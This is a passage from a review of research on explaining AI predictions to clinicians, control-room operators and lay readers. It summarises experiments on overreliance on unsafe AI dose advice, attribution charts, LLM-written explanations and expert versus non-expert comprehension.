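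Unlike the experiments above, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) gave clinicians some advice that the researchers knew to be dangerous. The experiment took place in a mock ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors each treated six patients with sepsis. They prescribed fluid and a vasopressor, saw a recommendation attributed to an AI, and then confirmed or changed their doses. The researchers had invented the recommendations. Four were safe, and two called for extreme doses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure.

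Doctors said they would stop the AI from giving the dose automatically for 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if it includes doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. The paper's abstract gives 92% as the share who rejected unsafe advice, which is somewhat generous because some of those doctors only asked for help.

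Doctors with less than five years in intensive care stopped 79% of the unsafe recommendations and more experienced doctors stopped 83%, a gap too small to show that experience made a difference. The less experienced doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for the others. In this setting, knowing when to ask for help may have been junior doctors' main protection. In one of the unsafe cases, the nurse tried to persuade each doctor to accept the recommendation, and two junior doctors changed their minds and allowed the dangerous dose.

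Refusing the advice did not always leave doctors unaffected by it. On average, the vasopressor dose shifted by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. Festor and colleagues also measured influence as a proportion:

$$\text{influence} = \frac{\text{final dose} - \text{initial dose}}{\text{AI's dose} - \text{initial dose}}$$

If a doctor plans 200 ml of fluid per hour, sees a recommendation of 400 and settles on 250, the recommendation's influence is 0.25, because the doctor moved a quarter of the way towards it. Safe and unsafe recommendations did not differ significantly in influence. Unsafe recommendations are further from the doctor's first choice, though, so the same influence means a larger change in dose. The doctors most affected by unsafe recommendations tended to be those who asked for help, which limits the danger if a senior colleague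 is available.

### What doctors looked at

All the doctors in the mock ward saw four explanations at once: a description of how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, the predicted change in the risk of death, the five most important measurements, and the three past cases that had most influenced the model. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed the gaze of the 19 doctors, out of 38, whose tracking glasses worked. If explanations help doctors catch bad advice, doctors might study them more closely when the advice looks wrong.

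The doctors' eyes paused on the AI screen 962 times on average in unsafe cases, 37% more than the 704 times in safe ones. Each explanation received about 94 pauses in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, a difference of about 25% that was not statistically significant. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not clearly protect doctors from bad advice, but they acknowledge that the sample was too small to detect a difference. Because the increase for the explanations was not far below that for the whole screen, doctors may have consulted the explanations somewhat more in unsafe cases.

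The explanations for each patient were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so even a doctor who read them carefully could not have found the flaw in the unsafe advice from them. The study therefore shows that doctors can recognise an extreme dose with their own knowledge, but it is not a fair test of whether a good explanation would help them recognise a subtler error.

The doctors rated the explanations in general at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but the past cases at only 1.4. By contrast, the lay people in the study by Jeyakumar and colleagues strongly preferred similar heartbeats to highlighting. However, the heartbeats were pictures, while the past cases in the ward were mostly text, which takes longer to read at a bedside. As in the 2023 experiment, ratings predicted behaviour poorly, since doctors did not look more at the explanations they rated as more useful.

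### Recent trials and reviews

Later researchers have repeated the three-way comparison between no AI, a prediction alone and a prediction with an explanation. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients under these three conditions. The researchers judged the doses against those of an expert panel, a standard that the sepsis studies lacked. Their first analysis of accuracy found a slight but not statistically significant improvement. With so few clinicians, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

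The wording of an explanation may matter more than its presence. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) compared showing clinicians a result alone, with SHAP, and with both SHAP and a clinical interpretation. Clinicians accepted the advice most readily when it came with the clinical interpretation. They also rated that version the most usable, at 73 out of 100, compared with 69 for the result with SHAP and 60 for the result alone. But a fluent medical rationale could also make wrong advice more persuasive.

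In Perioperative ORACLE, a larger randomised trial published in 2024, machine learning assistance did not make anaesthesia clinicians working by telemedicine more accurate at predicting complications after surgery. The AUC for predicting death was 0.793 with assistance and 0.780 without, and for kidney injury it was 0.734 with assistance and 0.688 without. These differences could be due to chance. *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* sets out the trial's hypothesis that assistance would improve accuracy.

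*Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI*, a 2026 review, attributes this to clinicians anchoring on their own predictions. Anchoring is probably only part of the explanation, because the assisted clinicians agreed with the models more closely than the unassisted clinicians did. Moving towards a model's prediction improves accuracy only if the model is right where the clinician would have been wrong. The contrast with Prescience is also a reason not to generalise from five anaesthetists and a set of selected cases.

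Wang and colleagues reviewed research in anaesthesia up to March 2026. They found no prospective trial that compared AI with and without explanations on outcomes around surgery, and none showing that explained recommendations improve patients' outcomes. They point out that anaesthetists already rely on devices whose workings they cannot inspect, such as monitors of the depth of anaesthesia, when there is enough evidence of benefit. On this view, a good trial of the predictions may be a better way to earn clinicians' confidence than an explanation.

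### How far expertise protects against errors

Overreliance means following a model when it is wrong. The mock ward experiment shows that medical training protects substantially against gross errors. Doctors there would still have let about one in six unsafe recommendations go ahead, although some of them asked for help. Festor and colleagues made the doses deliberately extreme, so doctors would probably miss more errors that look reasonable. Nagendran and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. In another study they cite, specialists in reading X-rays rejected poor advice much better than other doctors but were still sometimes misled. Neither task involved time series, but both studies suggest that the relevant expertise is narrow and that a medical degree alone offers limited protection.

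Expertise also leads doctors to reject correct advice. The anaesthetists in the Prescience experiment would have forecast better if they had copied the model's figures instead of adjusting them. Doctors in the mock ward would have stopped more than a quarter of the safe recommendations. However, "safe" meant only that the dose was not extreme, so a doctor could reasonably prefer a different one.

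Doctors have better reason to adjust a prediction when they have information that the model lacks. Before using Prescience, four anaesthetists listed the factors they considered most important before an operation. Lung disease came second and asthma fourth, but the hospital's records captured neither well, and neither appeared as important in the model. An attribution display can score only the information in the model's input. An anaesthetist who knows that a patient has severe asthma therefore has good reason to raise the estimate, even though nothing on the screen would prompt it. Similarly, eleven of the clinicians in the sepsis study by Sivaraman and colleagues said they would decide after a further check at the bedside, such as raising the patient's legs to see how the circulation responds.

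Explanations can reveal some faults that a risk figure alone would not. Prescience's preoperative predictions depended partly on which of two hospitals the patient was in, probably because one was a major trauma centre. A doctor elsewhere who saw "hospital" among the leading factors would have reason to doubt the figure. Such warnings could be useful because researchers often don't test models outside the place where they built them. According to *Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI*, an earlier review of 103 prediction tools found that only 13% had been externally validated.

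Clinicians need knowledge of machine learning to notice other faults. Prescience was trained on operations in which anaesthetists were already treating their patients, so it predicts risk under the usual care. Some patients may have a low predicted risk because doctors normally intervene. An anaesthetist who took that low risk as a reason not to intervene would misread it, however well they understood the lungs. Lundberg and colleagues hope that explanations will show when a prediction depends on the doctor's own actions, but they did not test this. In the mock ward, 21% of the doctors had taken part in AI research, and Festor and colleagues found no sign that this changed the main results, but with only about eight such doctors, the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

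There is much less evidence on whether expertise protects against a wrong explanation. Nagendran and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with non-clinicians in which explanations made advice more influential, regardless of their quality. The participants may have taken the presence of an explanation as a sign that the advice was sound. Clinicians might be harder to persuade, since several in the sepsis studies questioned measurements that made no medical sense. A wrong explanation that named plausible measurements would be a harder test. Nagendran and colleagues outline an experiment that could include such a test, with six conditions that combine safe or unsafe advice with a good explanation, a poor one or none.

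## Studies that compare groups with different knowledge

Each experiment described so far tested one kind of reader. Baer and colleagues' volunteers judged abstract curves, while the anaesthetists who tried Prescience judged recordings of real operations, so differences between their results could come from the tasks as much as from the people. A direct comparison gives the same task and displays to groups with different knowledge. Several researchers have made such comparisons, but on time series they have mostly grouped people by their knowledge of computing, without measuring their knowledge of the field the data come from.

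### Computer scientists and others with a sales forecast

*TSFeatLIME* (Ma, McAreavey and Liu, 2024) tested 160 people recruited online, half of whom had a background in computer science. In each half, 40 people saw explanations of a forecast and 40 did not.

The explanations came from a version of LIME adapted to forecasts. It splits a series into a smooth moving average and the fluctuations around it, then swaps blocks of fluctuations to make altered copies that still look plausible. It also fits a simple linear model, whose inputs can be lags (single past values) or rolling windows (averages over several past values). If the last five months were 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, the most recent lag is 50 and the three-month rolling average is 40. The reader sees a chart of the linear model's weights.

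Participants saw a year of monthly data and the model's forecast for the next month. They answered questions such as whether the forecast would go up, go down or stay the same if sales in a particular month had been higher. This is a form of forward simulation in which participants predict only the direction of the change. Each of the eight questions had three possible answers, so guessing would earn 2.7 points on average.

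Ma and colleagues compared the scores with a Mann–Whitney test, which pairs every person who saw explanations with every person who did not and counts how often each group scored higher. Ties count as half for each group, and the statistic *U* is the smaller of the two counts. With 40 people in each group there are 1,600 pairs, so a *U* near 800 means neither group tended to score higher.

| Background | *U* | *p* | Pairs won by the side with more wins | Effect size |
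|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not computer science | 559 | 0.021 | 65% | 0.30 |
| Computer science | 794 | 0.958 | 50% | 0.01 |

The last two columns follow from the published *U* values. The effect size is the rank-biserial correlation, the share of pairs won by one side minus the share won by the other:

$$r = 1 - \frac{2U}{n_1 n_2}$$

Among people without a computer-science background, those who saw explanations did better, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Among computer scientists, there was no sign of a benefit. Ma and colleagues conclude that the explanations were "significantly more effective" for the first group, but they tested each group separately and did not test whether the effects differed. Finding a clear effect in one group and an unclear effect in the other does not establish such a difference.

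The missing comparison is easy to approximate. If explanations had no effect, the standard error of *r* with 40 people on each side would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_2+1}{3\,n_1 n_2}} = \sqrt{\frac{81}{4800}} \approx 0.13$$

The difference between the two effects is 0.29, with a standard error of 0.13 × √2, or about 0.18, which gives *z* ≈ 1.6 and *p* ≈ 0.11. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.07 to 0.65, so the data are consistent with either a large advantage for people outside computer science or none. Many participants must have had tied scores on a nine-point scale, which would make the standard error slightly smaller, but *z* would reach the usual threshold of 1.96 only if about two-thirds of participants had the same score.

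If the true difference is as large as the observed one, an experiment would need about 120 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is three times as many as Ma and colleagues had.

### What helped the people who improved

The people who saw the chart also received a written correction after each round. It included the rule for reading the chart, which is that raising a past value raises the forecast if the value's contribution is positive and lowers it if the contribution is negative. Every question asked what would happen if a past value changed, so anyone who remembered the rule could read most of the answers off the chart. The people without explanations received no corrections. The improvement could therefore have come from the chart, the correction or both, and a group that saw the chart without corrections would have helped to separate their effects.

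The rule also works only because this chart shows weights. In the invented oxygen model, the latest reading of 92% contributed +2.5 to the risk score, but raising that reading would lower the risk. Someone who learned the rule from Ma and colleagues and applied it to a SHAP chart of a patient's oxygen would get the direction backwards.

Computer scientists may also have had less to gain from explanations because they already scored well from the line chart alone. This is a guess, since the published results do not include average scores for the groups. However, more than half of the computer scientists found lags and rolling windows easy to understand, while more than half of the others found them difficult. Time spent on the study is another possible factor. People outside computer science spent 21 minutes with explanations and 17 without, while computer scientists spent 20 and 18, though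 times varied widely within every group.

The participants' opinions would have led to a different conclusion. People with a machine-learning background were more likely than others to say that a general overview of the model was helpful. Nearly half of those who saw explanations said the explanations made them more confident in AI systems, whether or not they had studied computer science.

Neither half of the sample was chosen for its knowledge of the data, which included furniture sales. A furniture buyer with a history degree would have counted as a non-expert, and a programmer who had never worked in retail as an expert. The result is evidence that people without technical training can follow an attribution chart if someone teaches them how to read it. It does not show whether an anaesthetist and a patient's relative need different displays.

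### Forecasts explained in words

A language model can turn attribution scores into sentences, which might help readers who find charts difficult. *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a homeowner who sees "lag_1: +0.23" beside a forecast of next week's electricity use. A language model can tell the homeowner that last week's high consumption is pushing the forecast up.

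Three language models wrote 660 explanations of forecasts of one French household's weekly consumption. The models sometimes had SHAP or LIME scores to work from and sometimes had only the forecast, the recent data and the forecasting model's usual error. The only raters were two language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, which scored each explanation from 1 to 5 after being told to act as a non-technical user or as a machine-learning expert.

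| Average score | With SHAP | With LIME | Without attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a lay user | 4.32 | 4.31 | 4.31 |
| Relevance to a machine-learning expert | 3.97 | 3.94 | 3.78 |
| Accuracy | 4.53 | 4.57 | 4.49 |
| Help in judging the forecast | 4.30 | 4.31 | 4.38 |

On average, attributions affected only the simulated expert's score. They accounted for only about 2% of the variation in that score, compared with 50% for the choice of language model that wrote the text. For texts written by DeepSeek-R1, however, adding SHAP scores raised the simulated lay user's rating from 4.61 to 4.84. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the two judges, and language models tend to favour writing from their own family. Averaging its scores with GPT-4's reduces that bias.

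The two simulated readers also judged the same texts, which Lukassen and colleagues had instructed every language model to write for a lay user in at most 200 words. A slightly higher expert score therefore means that a machine-learning expert might find a little more substance in a text written for lay users. The comparison did not include texts written for experts, nor did it cover experts in electricity demand, since the simulated expert's knowledge was in machine learning.

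A judge that acts as a lay user may also fail to predict what a real lay user would overlook or object to. In one of the published explanations, the forecast is 175.44 kilowatt-hours, which is 23.44 above the SHAP base of 152. The five contributions supplied to the language model add up to only 5.35, leaving about 18 kilowatt-hours unaccounted for. The explanation never mentions this gap, although it is larger than the contribution of about 12 from last week's consumption, which the text names as the main driver. The text also includes a claim that was not in the scores, that autumn weather may reduce the need for heating or cooling. A machine-learning expert might add up the contributions and notice the gap, but a homeowner would probably find the text clear and complete.

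Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the quality of the writing, not whether it helps anyone make better decisions. The scoring method they used has reached a correlation of about 0.51 with human ratings, so people's judgments can differ considerably from its scores.

### Language models as substitute readers

A language model also read most of the explanations in *XForecast*, the 2024 study in which people drew their own forecasts. The researchers asked GPT-4 to predict a forecast with and without a written explanation, and counted the explanation as good if it improved the prediction.

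The researchers chose GPT-4 because it responded to explanations. Llama-3, another language model, often predicted the forecasts better than GPT-4 when neither had an explanation, but it gained little from one. On one dataset, an explanation reduced GPT-4's error from 0.453 to 0.207, while Llama-3's error rose from 0.258 to 0.271. GPT-4 was a sensible choice for ranking explanations, but since the two models responded so differently to the same text, neither is a safe substitute for an anaesthetist or a patient. GPT-4's predictions also improved when the explanation described a random forecast, though less than with a correct one, so part of the gain came from something other than learning about the forecasting model. The human part of the study did not compare experts with non-experts.

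Pourghasem's (2025) master's thesis at Leiden University, *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models*, reports a study with only 12 participants. They read explanations of a model that recognised activities such as walking or sitting from motion sensors. Three participants counted as experts because they rated their own familiarity with explainable AI at 4 or 5 out of 5. For each of 12 recordings, every participant compared two explanations, one produced from a fixed template and the other written by a language model.

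Both groups preferred the language model's text in 77.8% of their responses. Experts chose text and plots together as the most helpful format 81% of the time, and non-experts did so 68% of the time. These results are weak evidence that experts and non-experts want the same thing, because the study had only three experts and the two groups read different texts. Pourghasem had asked the language model to write in more technical detail for the experts.

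The template's texts were faithful by construction, since a fixed rule copied the attribution scores into sentences. The nine non-experts still rated the language model's texts as more faithful, a tendency the three experts did not show. Pourghasem suspects that people found the template less clear and therefore rated it lower on everything. If larger studies confirm this difference between the groups, lay readers may be especially likely to mistake fluent writing for accurate writing.

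Ratings in a somewhat larger study showed a similar pattern. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) asked ten novices and ten machine-learning experts to use three explanation methods, including SHAP, on tabular data rather than time series. The novices were more satisfied, and the experts more often wanted further detail, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.082). The researchers infer that novices benefit from simple explanations while experts need depth. However, participants used and rated only one set of explanations, so the study did not test whether a simpler or deeper version would have served either group better.

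### The public and medical students

The studies above divide people by technical knowledge. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to comparing them by domain knowledge. In that study, 94 members of the public and 69 medical students saw the same explanations of cancer risk. The data described patients at a single visit, so this was not a time-series study, but the explanations were a familiar kind of attribution.

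The predictions came from QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from symptoms and other facts. One fictitious patient was a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, a poor appetite and difficulty swallowing, whose estimated risk of cancer of the stomach or gullet was 31.9%. Participants saw explanations of such estimates from two methods, SHAP and Occlusion-1. Occlusion-1 replaces one fact at a time with the value for a healthy 40-year-old and records how far the estimated risk falls. Without the difficulty swallowing, this patient's estimated risk would fall by 30.8 percentage points, to about 1%.

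Occlusion-1 sounds simpler, but its numbers are also easy to misread. For this patient, age accounts for another 28.7 points, indigestion for 22.1, smoking for 17.7 and appetite for 11.3, while body weight takes off 2.2. Occlusion-1's numbers add up to 108 points, more than three times the whole risk. The total can exceed the risk because the facts reinforce each other in the algorithm, so removing any one also removes much of the effect of the others. Readers will misunderstand the numbers if they treat them as shares of the risk, as they can with SHAP.

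Rago and colleagues tested for this by asking participants to choose the correct meaning of the percentages from four descriptions. One of the wrong answers was that each percentage is the portion of the risk due to that fact. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The published odds convert to the following chances of a correct answer:

| | SHAP | Occlusion-1 |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 32% | 24% |
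| Medical students | 24% | 39% |

Only the medical students' result for Occlusion-1 was reliably better than guessing. This does not establish a difference between the groups, because a rough test of 39% against 24% gives *z* ≈ 1.4, which chance could easily produce. Neither group recognised the meaning of Occlusion-1 significantly more often than that of SHAP.

People could still read the charts well enough to find the longest bar, even though they did not know what its length meant. When asked which fact mattered most, 72% of the public and 86% of the students answered correctly for at least three of their four patients. Both groups also believed they understood the explanations fairly well. The public rated their understanding at 5.6 out of 10 for SHAP charts and 6.6 for Occlusion-1 in text form, and the students gave 6.2 and 6.7.

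Medical training helped little with the definitions, which makes sense because choosing the right one requires machine-learning knowledge. A medical student knows that difficulty swallowing is a warning sign of this cancer, but medical courses don't teach how SHAP averages over combinations of inputs. A better test of medical knowledge would have been to show participants risk estimates, some of them wrong, and ask which to distrust. Practising doctors might do better on such a test than these students, who were 22 on average and had limited clinical experience.

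Both groups rated their understanding higher for Occlusion-1 in sentences than for SHAP in a chart. The public also rated the sentences higher than an Occlusion-1 chart with the same content, so at least part of their preference was for text. The students showed no such preference. Rago and colleagues did not test SHAP in sentences because they found no short, accurate way to put it into words. A designer who wants to replace a SHAP chart with text for patients will face the same difficulty, and a language model used to write that text may produce something simple but slightly inaccurate.

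### Changing the task instead of the people

Medical students differ from the public in age, education and practice at taking tests, and any of these could affect how well they read an explanation. One way to avoid this problem is to compare tasks that people know different amounts about. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared four types of explanation on two tasks, neither of which involved time series. Participants judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years in one task, and which kind of tree covered a piece of land in the other. People feel that they know more about the first. The study measured whether people understood the model, noticed when it was uncertain, and trusted it more when it was right than when it was wrong.

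This design crosses familiarity with type of explanation, which none of the time-series studies above does. Its weakness is that crime and forestry differ in more than familiarity. One dataset may be easier to read, or one model may make more obvious mistakes. Feeling knowledgeable about crime is also different from having a parole officer's professional experience.

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, matched their tasks more closely. They showed 96 people explanations by example for a model that recognized handwritten digits. The model's task was the same throughout, but some digits were the familiar 0 to 9 and others were numerals from Kannada, a language of southern India. Familiarity affected how quickly people responded, whether they thought the model was correct and how helpful they found the examples. These effects differed between the model's correct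 and incorrect answers.

This is relevant to the proposal to give lay readers examples. A reader who knows what a 7 looks like can see whether the model's "similar" cases really are similar, but someone who cannot read Kannada can only compare general shapes. A lay reader judging whether five heart traces resemble a sixth is in much the same position.

### Wrong explanations do more harm to non-experts

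Experts may differ from non-experts most when an explanation is wrong. In a 2024 experiment by Morrison and colleagues, people identified birds with help from an AI, and some of the explanations were deliberately wrong or did not match the picture. Baer and colleagues report that the wrong explanations made people less accurate and harmed non-experts most. The experiment compares domain knowledge because the experts knew about birds, not algorithms.

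This is probably because a bird expert can check the explanation against the picture. If the text describes a red crown but the picture shows a brown one, the expert has reason to doubt both the explanation and the answer. This matches the theorem of Chen and colleagues, which implies that people can use an explanation to catch an error only if they know something about the task. It also suggests that a display that is sometimes wrong may be tolerable for anaesthetists but harmful for a patient's family.

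A misplaced heatmap may be harder to catch than a misdescribed bird, however. The bird explanations contradicted something people could see, but a red strip over part of a trace is often too vague to contradict anything. Expertise may therefore give much less protection against misplaced heatmaps, and we cannot tell from the bird experiment how much less.

Wrong explanations can also have lasting effects. Baer and colleagues describe a later experiment in which people identified architectural styles using written explanations. Incorrect explanations reduced the accuracy of people and AI working together, and people did worse on their own afterwards. Someone who wears a glucose sensor at home and learns about their condition partly from the app could form a false belief about food or exercise from a wrong explanation.

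### An experiment that would answer the question

None of the studies described here gives different types of explanation to both domain experts and non-experts on the same time series. Such a comparison is needed to support Schlegel and Keim's recommendation to use counterfactuals for non-experts and attributions for experts.

Some invented figures show what the experiment would have to find. Suppose people decide correctly whether to act on an alarm at the following rates:

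| | Attribution | Counterfactual | Advantage of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 75% | 70% | +5 points |
| Non-experts | 55% | 60% | −5 points |

Here the recommendation is right, and the difference between the two advantages is 10 points. If non-experts scored 60% with attributions and 55% with counterfactuals, experts would still do better overall, but attributions would have a 5-point advantage in both groups, so there would be no reason to build two displays. A study that tests only one type of explanation, as Ma and colleagues did, cannot distinguish these cases even with thousands of participants.

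The experiment could follow Wang and Yin in using two kinds of data, such as oxygen traces from surgery and temperature records from a chemical reactor. Anaesthetists and plant operators would judge both kinds, so each group would be experts on one task and non-experts on the other. If attributions worked better for each group on its own data, and counterfactuals worked better on the other group's data, neither the difficulty of one dataset nor the general ability of one group could easily explain the result.

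Each participant would see some cases with the prediction alone, some with an attribution and some with a counterfactual, in random order. Comparing each participant's results across these conditions matters because experts are scarce. Most hospitals would be unable to recruit the 120 people per group estimated from Ma and colleagues' results, and the Prescience study had five anaesthetists. Everyone should get the same training and corrections whichever explanation they see. A short test of machine-learning knowledge would show whether that knowledge matters separately from knowledge of the field.

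The cases should come from records with known outcomes, and the model should be wrong on some of them. In one part, participants would predict the model's output (forward simulation). In another, they would see the output and decide whether to act on it. If Chen and colleagues are right, explanations would help non-experts mainly with the first part. A few cases should pair a correct prediction with a misplaced attribution, to test whether expertise protects heatmap readers as it protected bird experts.

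The experiment would also need a third group with no monitoring experience of any kind, such as patients' relatives, because an operator who has spent years watching trends on a screen is not a typical lay reader of an oxygen trace.

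## Interviews and observation with operators, clinicians and patients

Experts are scarce, so researchers often interview a handful of them or watch them use a prototype. Five or fifteen people are too few to show how common it is to misread an explanation in a particular way. But watching them can reveal a misreading that nobody thought to test for, and asking them about it can show where it came from.

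### A hidden forecast in two control rooms

Brorsson and colleagues worked with 14 control-room operators from a copper mine and a paper pulp mill for their 2024 test with a covered forecast. The mine's operators run flotation, in which particles of copper mineral stick to air bubbles and float out of the crushed ore. The processes at both sites respond slowly to adjustments, so operators have to think ahead.

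The forecasts came from a Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network that also produces a weight for each input. A dashboard showed the forecast, the accuracy of earlier forecasts, a grid of importance scores for the sensors and, on request, each sensor's readings. Operators first explored the dashboard without any explanation from the researchers, saying aloud what they thought they were seeing. This showed that operators who knew little about AI could not make sense of the importance scores.

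The researchers then hid the forecast. Of the 13 operators, 4 used the explanations to predict it, and all 4 had shown a better understanding of these displays earlier in the session. Brorsson and colleagues suggest that the other nine may have relied on their usual sensors because they did not understand the explanations. Because the sample is so small, the share of operators who would use such explanations could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 58%.

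The published group sizes do not match. The participant description lists eight mining and six pulp operators, but the results cover six from mining and seven from pulp, and a later passage mentions all eight from mining. Brorsson and colleagues may have swapped the mining and pulp labels in their results, in which case one mining operator's result is missing. A swap would not change the total of 4 out of 13.

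In the mining group, even the familiar method worked badly. All eight operators struggled to find the information they needed. The researchers learned only after a series of follow-up questions that the dashboard lacked sensors the operators normally rely on. Without those questions, someone might have blamed the explanations or the operators. Because the sensors were missing, the result is poor evidence about whether operators could use importance scores on a display with the right sensors. Safety rules also kept the prototype out of the control room, so nobody tried it while running a real process.

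### Importance mistaken for cause

Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, analysed what the same operators said. Most did not understand the importance grid at first glance. Those who knew less about AI often assumed that an important sensor would cause the forecast quantity to change, so pulp operators wondered why the Kappa value, the measure of remaining lignin, was important for forecasting the Kappa value. It makes no sense as a cause of its own change, but it is an obvious predictor because a slow process tends to stay close to its latest value.

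The mine's model also used the day of the month, and operators did not understand how it related to copper. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such inputs may be unsuitable for users with little machine learning experience. Hiding them would make the display easier to read but less correct. The operators had reason to be puzzled, since a model that depends on the date may have learned a pattern that exists only in its training data.

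A more dangerous misunderstanding was that the model, which could only forecast, also adjusted the important variables by itself to improve the result. Most operators believed this, and a few thought it could change the dose of chemicals in the mine, or the H-factor in the mill, a figure that combines cooking time and temperature. Control rooms already have automatic functions that calculate and apply doses, and operators assumed that the new system was similar. An operator who thinks the software is correcting a problem may wait instead of acting. A plain notice that the model only makes forecasts might prevent this, but improving the attribution scores would not.

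Some operators also misread the bands showing the accuracy of earlier forecasts as the range in which the process should stay. Even after the researchers corrected this, operators generally did not use the bands to judge a forecast.

The importance grid helped operators decide which sensors to look at first. They had more trouble working out why a sensor had a high score, even with its readings on the screen. Zhang and colleagues conclude that importance scores alone are not enough for operators. This conclusion is well supported for first-time users, but operators who used the display every day might learn to read it.

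### The chart that power-plant operators liked best

In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues describe a dashboard for a coal-fired plant in Boxberg, Germany. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce sensor readings from normal operation. When the plant behaves unusually, the network reproduces the readings badly, and the size of the error is the anomaly score. A ring chart shows how much each sensor contributes to this error. Operators can select a sensor to see its actual trend next to the network's version, which approximates normal behaviour. The dashboard also shows similar past anomalies and any alarms from the same period.

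In September 2023, the researchers interviewed five operators for about 15 minutes each and asked them to rate each part of the dashboard from 0 to 4. The operators ranged from trainees to people who had worked there for 40 years. All five gave the ring chart the highest rating because it would help them decide where to send a colleague to inspect the equipment. They also liked the comparison of actual and normal trends, which takes many manual steps in their existing system.

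The ring chart ranks sensors by the detector's own error, and similar rankings did badly in the computer tests by Stanzione and colleagues and by Fung and colleagues. The Boxberg chart may be more accurate, but operators could not have known that from a short interview. Dix and colleagues wanted the explanations to help operators tell real anomalies from false ones, but asked only for opinions. They had also presented their dashboard to the whole group before the interviews, which may have discouraged criticism.

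The operators' comments are more informative than their ratings. The chart labelled sensors with standard industry codes, which experienced control-room operators can read but young field operators often cannot, so the researchers added a translation. Both groups work in the same plant and most studies would count both as domain experts, but the young field operators needed different labels.

Operators also worried about a button for rejecting anomalies, because a colleague who always clicked "object" could teach the system to stop showing real ones. They agreed that the AI should only raise alerts and never intervene in the plant by itself.

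*Explainability Requirements for Time Series Forecasts* (2024) tested whether five types of explanation helped 23 people at a medium-sized German energy company understand forecasts. Importance charts helped, as did decision trees, which set out a prediction as a sequence of yes-or-no questions. Explanations in words tended to confuse people. The researchers caution that other companies may get different results.

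The Boxberg interviews give some reason for that caution, because the idea of summarising the dashboard in a short paragraph came up there, and Dix and colleagues then added one. A summary next to a chart is easier to check than text that explains a forecast on its own. People who work with charts every day may also need words less than the members of the public who preferred sentences in Rago and colleagues' study of cancer risk.

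### Operators who wanted to test their own plans

In *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators*, Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues (2025) asked pulp mill operators to help design a forecasting display. The operators had already used an interface designed to collect their feedback, but it had not succeeded. The researchers interviewed five operators, held workshops with six and tested the resulting design with three who had not taken part before.

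The operators saw little point in rating forecasts, because only the AI would benefit. They considered an overview of the model's sensors essential. They also wanted a graph into which they could drag a planned action, such as a change to the H-factor, and see how the forecast changed. One tester said that at present "we guess a lot".

Such a graph lets operators write their own counterfactuals, using actions available to them. In the workshops and tests, domain experts were enthusiastic about this kind of explanation, although Schlegel and Keim had recommended attributions for experts and counterfactuals for non-experts.

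The answers would be useful only if the model had learned what the action does. Suppose operators have usually raised the H-factor when too much lignin remained. The records would then link a high H-factor with a high Kappa value, and a model could learn that raising the H-factor raises Kappa, although more cooking actually removes lignin and lowers Kappa. The three testers used a clickable mock-up, so they could judge whether they wanted the graph but not whether its forecasts were right.

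Hashmati and colleagues also propose letting operators choose among several models that rely on different sensors. They expect operators to abandon inaccurate models over time, but operators might choose a model because it uses the sensors they already favour rather than because it is accurate.

### Doctors and highlighted heartbeats

Beck and John (2025), in *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia Detection from Electrocardiograms*, surveyed medical professionals about two ways of explaining why a model had classified a heartbeat as abnormal. One was a saliency map, which coloured important parts of the trace red and unimportant parts green. The other showed three traces: the patient's heartbeat, a slightly altered version that the model would classify as normal, and an average heartbeat of the predicted type. All five respondents preferred the saliency map.

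Five people choosing at random between two options would all agree once in 16 times, so even a unanimous result is weak evidence. The respondents also only had to choose between sample pictures, not interpret them. A single sample does not show how much the maps vary. Beck and John compared four ways of calculating the maps and found that two produced cluttered pictures. The other two sensibly marked the pacemaker's sharp spike in a heartbeat triggered by a pacemaker. But for another type of abnormal beat, they marked a trough that has no role in the diagnosis, and the maps varied even among beats of the same type.

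An earlier study, *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021), shows how differently doctors can fare when they have to use the highlighting. In it, 11 physicians and three medical students classified single heartbeats with a model's help. One display showed the model's prediction, its probability and the parts of the trace that LIME scored highest. Another showed the 50 training heartbeats that were most similar according to the model, with a count of each type. Participants could select some of these and overlay their traces. In a third version, they could also stretch, compress, amplify or dampen the patient's trace and watch the result change.

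Each participant saw 12 heartbeats with each display, and the model was wrong about four of them. The table shows how often participants agreed with the model.

| Model's prediction | Highlighting | Similar heartbeats | Similar heartbeats with editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Wrong | 73% | 48% | 50% |

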